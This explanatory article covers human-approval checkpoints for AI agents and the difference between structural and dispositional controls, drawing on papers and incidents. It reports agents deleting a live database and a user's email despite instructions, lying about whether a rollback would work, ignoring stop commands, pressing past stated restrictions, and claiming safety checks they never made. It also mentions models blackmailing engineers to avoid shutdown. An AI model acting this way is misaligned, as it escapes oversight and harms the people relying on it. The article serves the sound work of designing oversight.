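# Checkpoints before AI actions: human approval, and structural versus dispositional controls

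## What a checkpoint is and where the idea comes from

In the governance of AI systems, a checkpoint is a point in a workflow where the system holds a proposed action until someone with authority approves it, changes it, refuses it or escalates it to someone with more authority or knowledge. Checkpoints matter most for agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools, in a loop of proposing, acting and reading the result. An action here means a single tool call with an effect outside the model, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message. A chatbot that gets a fact wrong leaves its reader a chance to notice. An agent with access to a company's bank account may have sent the money before anyone reads a word. (Programmers also use "checkpoint" for a saved copy of a program's state or of a model's weights, which is an unrelated sense.)

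An invented example makes the parts easier to see. A company, the operator, runs an agent that processes supplier invoices. On an ordinary day the agent proposes 1,000 actions:

| Proposed action (invented example) | Number per day |
|---|---|
| Look up a record | 900 |
| Edit a record | 80 |
| Make a payment under €5,000 | 15 |
| Make a larger payment | 4 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 1 |

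Most of this is routine and harmless. A lookup, for example, queries the company's database without changing it. The rarest line in the table is the one a fraudster would care about, because one false account number misdirects every later payment to that supplier, and each payment will look correct.

### The agent loop

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how developers build agents, describe the loop as a cycle of perceiving, retrieving, planning, acting and observing. For a checkpoint, four moments in that cycle count. With a single invoice they run as follows:

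1. Proposal. The model reads the invoice and the supplier's record and writes out a structured request to pay €3,200 to that supplier. The request is only text, and nothing has happened yet.
2. Tool call. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, picks up the request and sends it to the payment system as a command.
3. Effect. The money moves.
4. Result. The payment system returns a confirmation or an error, the harness adds it to the model's input, and the model plans its next step.

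A checkpoint fits most naturally between the proposal and the tool call. The model cannot make a payment itself; it can only produce text for the harness to carry out, and the harness can hold that text instead. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026), which describes an agent framework for businesses, puts its pause at this point. When the assessed risk of a tool call passes a set threshold, a component called the ToolGateway halts the call. The task then stays pending, even through a restart, until a person confirms it.

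A pause can also come earlier, inside the model's own reasoning. *Think Before You Act* (2026) adds a fixed block of instructions to the start of every agent's prompt. Before any consequential action, the agent must name the action, go through the governance rules, reason about whether the action complies, and give a verdict of proceed, self-correct or escalate. An audit log records the reasoning. This may well prevent mistakes, but the agent that proposes a payment also decides whether it needs a second look. The instruction block itself can't stop the tool call if the model skips a step or reasons badly. This is not a checkpoint under the definition above, because nobody other than the agent holds the action back.

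### Before, after, or on a trigger

People can enter the loop at different moments, and Zhou and colleagues describe three common arrangements.

When approval comes before the action, the agent stops at each potentially consequential step and waits for explicit confirmation. If the hypothetical invoice agent needed approval for every action, a reviewer would face 1,000 decisions a day, or about one every 29 seconds over an eight-hour shift. If only payments and the change of bank details needed approval, the reviewer would face 20 a day.

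With review after the action, the agent acts and a person inspects the results before the agent commits them or carries on. This suits the 80 record edits quite well, because a clerk who later finds a wrong address can restore the old one. It suits payments badly, because the reviewer learns of a loss after the money has gone and can perhaps prevent only the next one.

In the remaining arrangement, the agent runs on its own until a risk signal appears, then halts and requests human input. Zhou and colleagues give sensitive data, an irreversible operation, and confidence below a threshold as examples of such signals. If the trigger fires, a human must approve the action before it happens. Otherwise no one reviews the action, so the arrangement is only as reliable as its trigger. Software can check on every request whether a payment is €5,000 or more. A trigger based on the model's confidence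 works only if that confidence drops at the right times, and a well-forged invoice gives no reason for it to drop.

Operators mix these arrangements. Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has permission modes that range from full autonomy to user approval of every tool call, and Zhou and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust by task, tool and organisation. The simplest gate is a confirmation box. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), a comparison of existing agent frameworks, found that those running tools directly on the host machine rely more often on light checks such as user confirmation or command filtering. Every framework that isolated its tools in containers (sealed-off environments for running software) also had a policy engine, software that tests actions against written rules, compared with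 23% of the other frameworks. Confirmation boxes therefore tend to appear where there are few other safeguards, but this correlation between design choices does not show that they work worse.

Whether a check comes before or after the fact can also depend on how the system is defined. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve the word "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for review after the fact, and for policy and governance. Their example is an automated production line with a quality inspector at the end. If the system is defined as the machines alone, the inspector is reviewing finished output, which is oversight. If it also includes the inspector, it is a single system with a human in the loop.

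The same puzzle arises if the invoice agent's payments go into a batch that a clerk checks at four o'clock and the bank collects at five. The check comes after the agent's tool call but before the money moves. It seems most useful to define "before" by the effect rather than the tool call, which makes the check a checkpoint on the payment, provided the bank cannot collect the batch until the clerk releases it.

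### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when an action waits for that person's decision, and on the loop when the person watches and can step in but the action otherwise goes ahead. The practical test is whether a payment, for example, would still go out while the person is away, which happens only when the human is on the loop.

In practice, people use these terms more loosely. SAS's *The need for AI safeguards with human in the loop systems* (2025), a software vendor's blog post, treats the two as companion strategies, both immature. It illustrates the danger with a chatbot that writes an email to the user's boss and sends it through a "send email" tool before anyone has checked the text or the recipient. Verdantix's *Active Vs. Passive Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), from an analyst firm, uses "passive human-in-the-loop" for people who could intervene but are not actively doing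 so, which is the same as on the loop. The firm considers this the main way that business software currently guards against AI errors, and thinks it gives an illusion of governance. Cilurzo's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) counts four designs under the one phrase: mandatory approval, continuous monitoring, ultimate authority and pre-authorised autonomy. Only mandatory approval guarantees a checkpoint. These trade publications are decent evidence of how people use the terms, but weak evidence of what works. The loose usage matters because a buyer who is promised "a human in the loop" still doesn't know whether a payment will wait for someone's approval.

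A payment held for approval may still get no real scrutiny. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person approves decisions a computer has already made, and which nobody designed to respect that person's judgment. Elsewhere in the paper, they criticise schemes that rank systems by their level of autonomy. Those schemes borrow the military strategist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, but classify systems mostly by who decides and who acts. Boyd put nearly all the complexity into orienting, or making sense of the situation, and the familiar problems with human control (people lose track of what is going on, the context shifts, they trust the machine too much) are mostly failures of that stage. Manheim and Homewood do not apply this criticism to rubber-stamp approvals, but it fits them, since a clerk who sees only "Pay €3,200? Yes / No" has to decide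 without being able to make sense of the situation. They think a human in the loop can exercise effective control, but only if the system is deliberately designed for it and there is a substantive argument that the system as built achieves it.

### Where the name comes from

The phrase "Checkpoint-Based Governance" comes from Basil Puglisi, a consultant who spent twelve years in law enforcement. His self-published 2025 book, *Governing AI When Capability Exceeds Control*, applies it to "measurable human arbitration points" in content production, policy development and organisational decisions. The quoted wording is from the book's sales description, which also advertises verifiable compliance markers without naming any.

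*The Haia Recclin Model*, a white paper by Puglisi, describes his working method, which divides seven roles among several chatbots, including a researcher, an editor, and a "navigator" that challenges assumptions. A person makes the final decision on what the models produce, including disagreements that a vote among them leaves unsettled. That person approves the output, sends it back for another round or labels it provisional, and logs the reason. In one made-up scenario, an AI system recommends that a charity close a little-used community centre. The human arbiter keeps it open for the sake of isolated older people and records why.

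This is a practitioner's account of his own method, written partly to promote it, and the site that hosts it labels the text user-generated and unverified. Its figures come from his own work logs and from a trial of five models on a single prompt, and Puglisi lists the need for independent replication among the limitations. He also says that the framework does not solve control problems in autonomous agents, and he leaves integration with them to future work. That last limit matters here because his arbitration points mostly hold text, such as a draft or a recommendation, which a person then publishes or acts on. The invoice agent's proposals would take effect automatically if nothing held them. Applying the name to tool calls instead of drafts keeps his principle of a fixed, logged human decision, but the engineering has to come from elsewhere.

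Structural controls hold because of how someone built the system, while dispositional controls hold only as long as a model or a person is willing to comply. The white paper calls human oversight "structural" because people remain the arbiters of ethics, context and interpretation. It does not contrast this with "dispositional" or use the phrase "Checkpoint-Based Governance".

Palantir, the data-analysis company, also uses the word "checkpoint." Its Checkpoints feature prompts human users to justify an interaction, such as exporting data, and stores the justification with the user's name and the time. The feature checks a person and requires a reason, whereas a checkpoint on an AI agent requires a decision about whether the agent may proceed.

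### The same idea under other names

Much of the engineering behind checkpoints is old. *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for agent security, draws on privilege separation in operating systems. An ordinary program, even one that an attacker has taken over, cannot directly access the core of the system, because the hardware and operating system enforce the boundary rather than the program's own code. *Parallax* argues that prompts, output filters and training improve a model's judgments without constraining its actions, and compares relying on them to asking computer users to follow a security policy that nothing enforces.

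Others have described similar gates for agents. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) calls them "mandatory review gates" and requires approval from several qualified people once an action passes a risk threshold. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a "legal interlock", a layer of fixed rules outside the model that can escalate or deny an action. Deloitte's *AI observability and monitoring* describes an "Agent Action Enforcement Layer", which checks an agent's planned actions against policy before they reach critical systems. All three place the gate outside the model and before the action takes effect, but the *Ten Criteria* paper requires a human decision on every high-risk action, while the interlock and Deloitte's layer apply written rules or policies.

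*LERA* (Liu, 2026) goes furthest in turning the idea into a principle. Jing Liu, an independent researcher, argues that automated systems have detailed mechanisms for goals, optimisation, execution and feedback, but none for deciding whether to act at all. In most human-in-the-loop designs, Liu says, the system can still act without the human. People under pressure bypass approval workflows or fill in the record afterwards, and emergency stops come too late because the action has already begun. Liu calls the condition these designs share Default-Execute, meaning that the system may act unless someone interrupts it. LERA replaces this with Default-Block, under which the system cannot act until a judgment permits it.

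The architecture has two parts. A judgment layer, LERA-J, draws on algorithmic analysis, rules and human judgment, and issues a signal about whether the action may happen. It has no power to act. Every route to execution runs through a gate, LERA-G, which passes nothing until it has received and validated that signal. If J is the judgment, G(J) the gate's authorisation and E the execution, then E is defined only when G(J) is satisfied. Liu's comparison is with a circuit breaker, since no current flows until someone closes it. (The paper expands its acronym in two ways, and one of them, "Linda Energy Reliability Architecture", suits the comparison.)

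Liu would dislike the word "checkpoint" here, having denied that the paper's gate is a "procedural checkpoint", meaning a step that a workflow could skip. If a checkpoint is defined as something an action cannot get past without a decision, the disagreement is only about the word. Two of Liu's other claims are harder to accept. Liu insists that the gate is not an if–else construct, but in software a gate that validates a signal is a condition in code. It is hard to bypass because the agent has no other route to the payment system and cannot edit the gate. Liu comes close to saying this in the appendix, which defines a structural precondition as one that cannot be bypassed "without altering the system's architecture itself". Liu's claim that no existing approach changes the default is also too sweeping, because a coding agent set to require approval for every tool call already blocks by default.

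*LERA* is a conceptual paper that offers a definition, but no implementation, test, or evidence that systems built this way do less harm. Liu accepts that accountability will cause delay. He leaves open who or what makes the judgment, though he holds that for now only people, or institutions that people govern, can bear responsibility for irreversible consequences. He is concerned with ensuring that the judgment takes effect and treats its correctness as a separate problem, so a clerk who approves all 20 held requests every morning without reading them would fully satisfy LERA.

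## Telling a structural control from a dispositional one

Whether a control survives neglect, such as a clerk approving everything unread, depends on who neglects it. The test is to suppose that one party (the model, the reviewer or the operator) stops caring about the control while the others carry on as before. The control is dispositional relative to that party if the action could still run, and structural if it could not. For a model, "stops caring" is shorthand for anything that might lead its output away from an instruction, such as a mistake, an attacker's text or a flaw in training.

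### Five controls on the invoice agent

Suppose the hypothetical invoice agent receives a forged invoice for €3,200. Five controls might stop the payment. For each, the table shows whether the payment could still go out if just one party stopped caring.

| Control (invented example) | Only the model stops caring | Only the reviewer stops caring | Only the operator stops caring |
|---|---|---|---|
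| A prompt telling the agent to ask first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A staff rule to review payments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A confirmation box that someone can switch off | No | Yes | Yes |
| A payment key that the agent never holds | No | Yes | Yes |
| A bank that demands a second signature | No | No | Only if both signatories give way |

The prompt depends mainly on the model. A model that reads "ask first" will usually ask, but if it didn't, the harness would still send the payment request. The staff rule depends on the clerks, and on a manager who notices when they skip it. It requires clerks to review payments but doesn't hold any payment until they have, so an agent that pays immediately will do so before the review.

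The harness withholds the tool call until someone clicks the confirmation box, and the model cannot get around the box by ignoring it. A person with access to the settings can remove the box in seconds, so the control depends on the operator as well as on the reviewer who clicks. The "No" in the table applies only if the agent cannot edit files on the machine that stores the settings. Otherwise, a misbehaving model could switch the box off too.

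The payment system accepts no request without the payment key, which is a secret code. Suppose the reviewer enters it for each payment. Nothing the model writes can replace the code, but the control still depends on the reviewer and the operator, because the agent might persuade the reviewer to enter the code, and the operator might one day give it to the agent to save time.

The bank's demand for two signatures holds against more parties than any of the other controls. One careless reviewer cannot release anything alone, and the company cannot waive the requirement alone because the bank enforces it. The control still depends on the disposition of the two signatories together and on the bank's willingness to apply its own rule. If the second person signs whatever the first has signed, only one person is exercising judgement.

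### When an instruction to wait gives way

Prompts are the easiest of these controls to add, and two well-documented incidents show how they fail. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025), relying largely on Lemkin's own posts, reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze" that ruled out changes to live systems, and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data himself.

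When questioned, the agent apologized and said it had panicked. The apology is weak evidence about the cause because it is also generated text. The deletion is good evidence that the agent still had access to the live database during the freeze, and Replit's remedy was to remove that access. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation between development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. An agent confined to the development copy can't reach the live data, even if it misreads an instruction as badly as before.

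Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, encountered a different failure in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue tried the agent on a small test inbox, then released it on her real one, where it began rapidly deleting her email. In an explanation that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, Yue said she had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. She said the agent lost that instruction because her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software shortens a conversation that is too long for the model's input.

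A prompt can therefore fail even with a perfectly obedient model, because a model cannot obey an instruction it no longer receives. The lost instruction does not explain why the agent also ignored Yue when she told it to stop. Her screenshot shows it running deletion commands while she sent three such messages between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, and she ended up running to her computer to shut it down. If the agent had had read-only access to the mailbox, it could not have deleted any email, even after losing the instruction and ignoring her messages.

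Two incidents are too few to establish a failure rate, and journalists don't write about agents that waited for approval. But in *Parallax*, Joel Fokou gives reasons to expect more such failures. A model processes its safety instructions and an attacker's text through the same mechanism, and nothing in its architecture marks one as a command and the other as data. Long conversations weaken instructions further, because a series of harmless-looking steps can gradually shift what the model will accept. Fokou concludes that the part of a system that reasons must be unable to execute actions, the part that executes them must do no reasoning, and an independent validator must stand between the two. Under this design, the agent doesn't gain the ability to act, no matter how it goes wrong.

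Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, tested how well instructions restrain an agent. They gave an OpenClaw agent running on GPT-5.2 900 high-risk tasks, each with an explicit condition to respect. The agent continued along the forbidden course in 63% of them. Safety add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills, reduced this only to 58% or 59%, depending on the set. In many failures the agent acknowledged the restriction, added some cautious language and carried on by another route. The small effect of the add-ons is more worrying than the 63% rate itself. An ordinary invoice agent would probably ignore its clerk less often than that, because the tasks are adversarial by design and the scoring counts useful advice towards a forbidden goal as well as forbidden tool calls.

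### Adding enforcement to the same instructions

A fair comparison keeps the written instructions and adds enforcement. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* using FORGE, a monitor outside the agent. It records every message, tool call and result, and which of these could have influenced others. Before an action runs, FORGE checks the action and this history against formal rules. For example, one airline rule denies any booking that the customer has not confirmed.

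Palumbo and colleagues tested three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The agents had the full written policy in their prompts whether or not FORGE was running, but FORGE still blocked 93 tool calls in 68 of 600 airline trials and 153 calls in 131 of 1,368 retail trials. So in about one trial in ten, a capable model that had been given the policy attempted something that the formal version forbade. In 27 of the blocked retail calls, the agent had not obtained the customer's confirmation, a requirement almost identical to the invoice agent's "ask first".

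A blocked agent received an explanation and often found a permitted way to finish. Of the trials with a block, 52 of 68 for the airline and 108 of 131 for retail still ended in success. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail, although Gemini did slightly worse in both.

Both written policies require the agent to make only one tool call at a time, but Palumbo and colleagues did not translate that instruction into a formal rule, so it existed only in the prompt. The FORGE monitor enforced other rules but barely changed how often agents broke this one. Among the airline turns that used tools, agents made several calls at once in 34.5% without FORGE and 34.0% with it.

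*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest in which volunteers tried to manipulate an AI banking agent into making transfers it should not make. A policy engine outside the model checked each requested transfer against fixed rules, which took about 53 milliseconds. At the easiest level, the rules allowed large sums and almost any recipient, and 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). At the hardest level, none of the 879 attempts succeeded, and a prize of $5,000 went unclaimed.

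The fall to zero is limited evidence for the engine. At the hardest level the agent had no permitted capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so it could not pay anyone, including an honest supplier. The comparison shows that the engine enforces a refusal, but not that it can tell bad payments from good ones. The volunteers also chose their own levels, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the engine.

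Individual sessions provide better evidence. Participants repeatedly convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent. The model's judgement failed and it requested the transfer, but the engine blocked the payment because the sum exceeded a limit or the recipient was not on an approved list. So far, the engine can only allow or deny a request. The specification includes an option to escalate requests to a person, but the software does not yet support it.

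Newer models resist manipulation better, though none in a November 2026 comparison resisted it completely. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested 11 base models on tasks in Chinese. Attackers succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6 and 84.3% against the small model Qwen3-8B, the lowest and highest rates, with a mean of about 53.9%. Agents rarely verified what they were told, even when they had the tools to do so. A defensive prompt lowered the success rate, but it also led models to claim safety steps they had not taken. Such claims could mislead a reviewer at a checkpoint, who might be reassured by reading "confirmed with the supplier" when the agent never made the call.

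*Parallax* leaves the model out of its test. Fokou sent harmful tool calls straight to the boundary, as if an attacker already had full control of the agent. The validator blocked 98.9% of 280 adversarial cases in its default configuration, with no false alarms, and 100% at its strictest setting. Prompt instructions would block none of these calls, because the test removes the model that might have followed them. The figures therefore measure how well the validator works, but do not compare it with a well-behaved model.

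### A minimum that the model cannot lower

Enforcement can also leave part of the decision to the model. In *Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026, *Algorithms*), a model chooses how much scrutiny each case receives, while company policy sets a minimum.

The cases are new employees at a contact centre, who need accounts and access rights. For each one the model picks a level from an ordered list: standard, enhanced, or human approval required. Policy demands human approval when a person will have high data access and is also either a manager or a contractor. Ordinary software works out this minimum from the personnel record, outside the model and its prompt. If *m* is the model's choice and *f* is the minimum, the system carries out

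max(*m*, *f*),

meaning whichever of the two is more cautious. Suppose the model picks "enhanced" for a contractor with high data access. The minimum is human approval, so the case goes to a person. If the model picks human approval where policy asks only for "standard", its choice stands. When the model's output is unreadable, a fixed rule that respects the same minimum decides instead.

Pacella and colleagues ran this with two small models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, each with and without the minimum. They used 166 synthetic profiles, which an industrial partner had supplied and judged realistic. Policy required human approval for 43 of the profiles.

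| Configuration | Required approvals sent to a person (of 43) | Other cases sent to a person needlessly (of 123) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 alone | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 with the minimum | 43 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 43 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 with the minimum | 43 | 8 |

Without the minimum in place, Qwen2.5 detected the risk in all 43 sensitive cases but assigned them to "enhanced", one level below the human involvement that policy required. Its accuracy on whether a case needed a human was still 74.1%, because it never asked for one and was therefore right about all 123 profiles that didn't need one. The accuracy figure alone would hide its failure on every case that did. Qwen2.5 also gave the same profile the same level in all three runs only 73% of the time, which rose to 100% with the minimum in place.

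The perfect scores with the minimum follow from the formula, as Pacella and colleagues stress. One policy supplied both the minimum and the correct answers, so 43 out of 43 confirms that the software does what its designers specified. Only the results for the models alone could have come out differently. Neither model ever saw the policy, so Qwen2.5 was using its own discretion, which differed from the company's, rather than disobeying an instruction. This is a good argument against leaving a threshold to a model's own judgment of risk, but it is not evidence of how often a model would ignore a threshold it had been told about.

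The guarantee also holds only if the personnel record is accurate and nobody has tampered with it, and the evidence covers one process and two small models. Pacella and colleagues concede that a simple rule could make this decision without a model. The minimum doesn't prevent excessive caution, so Llama 3.1 still sent eight people's files to a reviewer unnecessarily.

A minimum of this kind could require the invoice agent to send every change of bank details to a person, however the model judges the request. The model could still send a person a €300 payment that looks wrong but that no rule covers.

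### The case for dispositions

That freedom matters because nobody can write down every harm in advance. The invoice agent might pay one bill twice under two reference numbers, or email one supplier's prices to a rival while answering a query. Uchibeke's engine judges each tool call separately, so several small transfers could add up to more than the limit was meant to allow. A draft of the next version addresses this gap. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot supply a condition that the policy's author left out. A model that consistently tends to protect the company's money might still stop in a case that nobody foresaw.

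Uchibeke's contest contains some evidence for this, although it appears to favor hard rules. At the easiest level, where the policy engine's rules were permissive, the model declined to request a transfer in 202 of the 788 attempts, and the engine denied five. Nearly all of the protection at that level came from the model's training.

Rules also block legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material that an agent reads. Their rules cut the rate of successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%, a drop large enough that many operators would switch the rules off. A stricter policy reduced task completion to 33.2%.

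A fixed rule is not necessarily more accurate than a model. *ActPlane* (2026) compared ways of enforcing policy on 190 recorded agent runs and found that fixed text patterns led to the right outcome in 45.3% of cases, and a language model filter in 48.4%. These scores include whether the agent recovered after feedback, so they do not measure the gate alone, but both are poor, and the fixed patterns did no better than the model.

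An agent can do some harm without passing through a gate. Palumbo and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if FORGE had blocked all of its tool calls. The attacks that still succeeded did so through the agent's final written answer, which no rule checked. This matters for human approval because a reviewer often knows about a payment mainly from what the agent has written. A dishonest agent without the payment key cannot make the payment itself, but it can still mislead the person who holds the key.

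Trained values can also affect behaviour in situations very different from the training. Earlier research at Anthropic had found that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. To address this, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. That cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test to about zero, although advising somebody else is a very different task from acting under pressure. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. If good conduct can spread from giving advice to taking action, it may also spread to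 a kind of invoice fraud that no rule mentions, whereas a written rule applies only to the cases it covers.

Such spread is uneven, though. In the same study, the training closest to the test failed to carry over, and in the manipulation study of November 2026, models that resisted one kind of attack could still be vulnerable to another. Attackers succeeded against one configuration, GPT-5.4-SP, 0.6% of the time by ordinary persuasion but 45.0% of the time when they injected instructions into its material. Claude Opus 4.6 was more vulnerable to persuasion than to injected instructions.

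An operator who buys a finished model has little way to tell which of its good behaviours will hold in a new situation. It still seems reasonable to rely on trained dispositions for the broad range of an agent's work, including the small judgements that no rule covers, but not for the one daily change of bank details, where a single lapse is expensive and a rule is easy to write.

### A guaranteed decision can still be a bad one

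A structural pause ensures that somebody or something decides before the action runs, but not that they decide well. One of Palumbo and colleagues' experiments illustrates this gap. In a multi-agent system that answers questions about drug safety, they required the agent that looks up official US drug labels to get a supervisor's approval first. The system made 40 unapproved lookups in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. It answered every question correctly in both cases.

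Each time FORGE blocked a lookup, it returned a message telling the agent to keep requesting approval until it came, and not to give up after a refusal. The experimenters wanted to see whether agents could work through several steps of authorisation. The design is reasonable for that purpose but alarming as a model of oversight. The gate worked in every trial, yet an agent could get past it by asking repeatedly, because an approval counted even if it followed several refusals of the same request.

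The airline rules have a smaller gap. They require the customer's confirmation before a reservation changes, but they accept a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation, for any reservation. A customer's confirmation of one change may therefore allow another that the customer didn't confirm.

*Parallax* has a version of this problem. Its validator settles most cases with hardcoded rules, but sends harder ones to a trained classifier and some to a language model. The agent cannot bypass the validator, so the boundary is structural relative to the agent, but the verdict on a difficult case still depends on another model's judgment.

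### Who can change the settings

Each of these systems also depends on conditions that its designers state. FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the monitor receives accurate facts, and it excludes any policy that would let an agent alter the policy itself. Uchibeke's engine provides no protection unless the software running the agent calls it. Fokou assumes that an attacker cannot modify the validator's program or the process that delivers it. The administrators of any of these systems can also remove a control they find irritating.

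Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a standing rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. A shell command is a typed instruction that can do anything from listing files to erasing them. Five per cent allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive, since a Python program can do nearly anything a shell command can. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

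Beyond those rules, 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. These are a company's own data, from a post that argues for replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer, and they do not show that harm followed. Some of these users may have been working in sealed-off environments where a bypass poses little risk, and a person who has used the bypass once may not use it often. Even so, the figures suggest that a permission prompt is not a fixed feature of the system, since it constrains the model only while the user leaves it on.

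The effort needed to remove a control varies widely. A Claude Code user can change the permission mode by pressing two keys. Anthropic's automated reviewer also has "hard denies", actions it is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants such an action has to leave the mode that uses the reviewer or run the command personally, which takes slightly more effort and makes the choice harder to overlook. Replit can remove the separation between its databases, but its agent and probably most of its customers cannot. A company that wants to drop a second-signature requirement has to persuade its bank.

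"Structural" is therefore a matter of degree, and the word means little unless we say whom the control constrains. A software supplier who calls an approval step structural may mean only that the model cannot skip it, while the buyer takes it to mean that nobody can. At the invented company, the bank's requirement for a second signature is structural relative to the model and to either clerk alone. It is also structural relative to the finance director, as long as the bank refuses to waive it. Relative to the two clerks together it is dispositional, because they could collude to get around it.

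## Choosing which actions must wait

Even if nobody can quietly remove an approval gate, someone still has to decide which actions it stops. For the hypothetical invoice agent, every harmless action a reviewer has to read takes attention away from the daily change of bank details.

### Forbid, allow, ask

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a fixed order for checking proposed actions. Software first blocks any action that matches a list of forbidden actions, then lets any that matches a list of allowed actions run. Actions that match neither list go to a person.

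The order matters because one action can match both lists. Suppose the company allows payments under €1,000 and forbids payments to accounts its bank has flagged. A €300 payment to a flagged account will go out unless the gate checks the forbidden list first. Sending actions on neither list to a person also matters, because an agent will eventually propose something nobody thought to list.

The invoice agent's forbidden list might include deleting the payment log and editing its own permissions. No clerk needs the agent to do either, so asking for approval would only create a chance that someone grants it by mistake. Lookups can go on the allowed list, and the change of bank details goes to a person for approval.

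Dayos, an automation company, sorted its own IT support tickets in much the same way, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, although the employee who raised the ticket confirms the fix and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. Another 30%, such as repairs to a failed connection between two systems, wait for an engineer's approval. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case shows that a company can run such a scheme, but without error rates for each tier, it doesn't show whether Dayos assigned tickets to the right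 tiers.

### What nobody can undo

Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage a mistake would do. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) divides reversibility into five classes and suggests a policy for each.

| Class | Suggested policy | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Act | Look up a record |
| R1, restorable | Act, then notify | Correct an address in a record that keeps its old versions |
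| R2, compensable at a known cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget | Order a licence that the seller will refund for a fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Ask every time | Give a new user access to the payment system |
| R4, irreversible | Never act alone | Email one supplier's prices to another |

The rule for R4 actions, "never act alone", is weaker than a ban because a person may still authorise them. An action's class depends on its consequences, so a change of bank details is more serious than it looks. Restoring the old account number takes seconds, but it does not recover payments already sent to the wrong account.

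An undo command is therefore a poor reason to let an agent act alone. Waghmare and Sufi require three things before they call an action restorable. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent's account must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring the old state can do damage. In their tests, an agent edited a file, somebody else edited it afterwards, and the undo procedure put back the original copy, which erased the other person's work in all eight cases. A procedure that merged the two versions kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when the edits overlapped. Most of the invoice agent's 80 daily record edits are probably restorable, but only if the undo procedure checks for later changes first.

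People also disagree about which class an action belongs in. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, whereas Waghmare and Sufi put changes of access in R3, because someone who had access for an hour may have copied the payroll. When Sufi rated 148 software tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 ratings matched the draft list the project had published earlier. Of the rest, 67 were more cautious and six were less cautious. One co-author's AI-assisted ratings are weak evidence of which list is right, but they suggest that two companies could apply the same five labels and stop quite different actions.

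The "allowed" list needs the same care, because an action that seems only to read can also send data. When an agent fetches a web page, the address it requests can carry company data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs under several policies, including 29 runs in which they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. A policy that paused writes but not reads would have paused 18 of those actions. A policy that also watched for data leaving through web requests would have paused all 29, while adding nine pauses across 1,209 harmless runs. The whole improvement depends on how they modelled web requests, and 29 runs of one model is a small sample.

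Deciding which actions must wait requires considering the size of the possible harm as well as whether the action can be reversed. A €2 payment to a stranger is irreversible, but the loss is trivial. Freezing every supplier's account for a day is easy to reverse, yet it might still stop a factory.

### An escalation rule, and the trouble with confidence

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, combines these considerations in one rule. With *q* as the agent's estimated chance of success, τ as a threshold and *B* as the amount it may spend alone, the agent escalates if

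*q* < τ, or the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds *B*.

*A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that need to contact people, has the same first two triggers. Its third instead requires the agent to ask when it is repeating itself without making progress or has used up its permitted number of steps.

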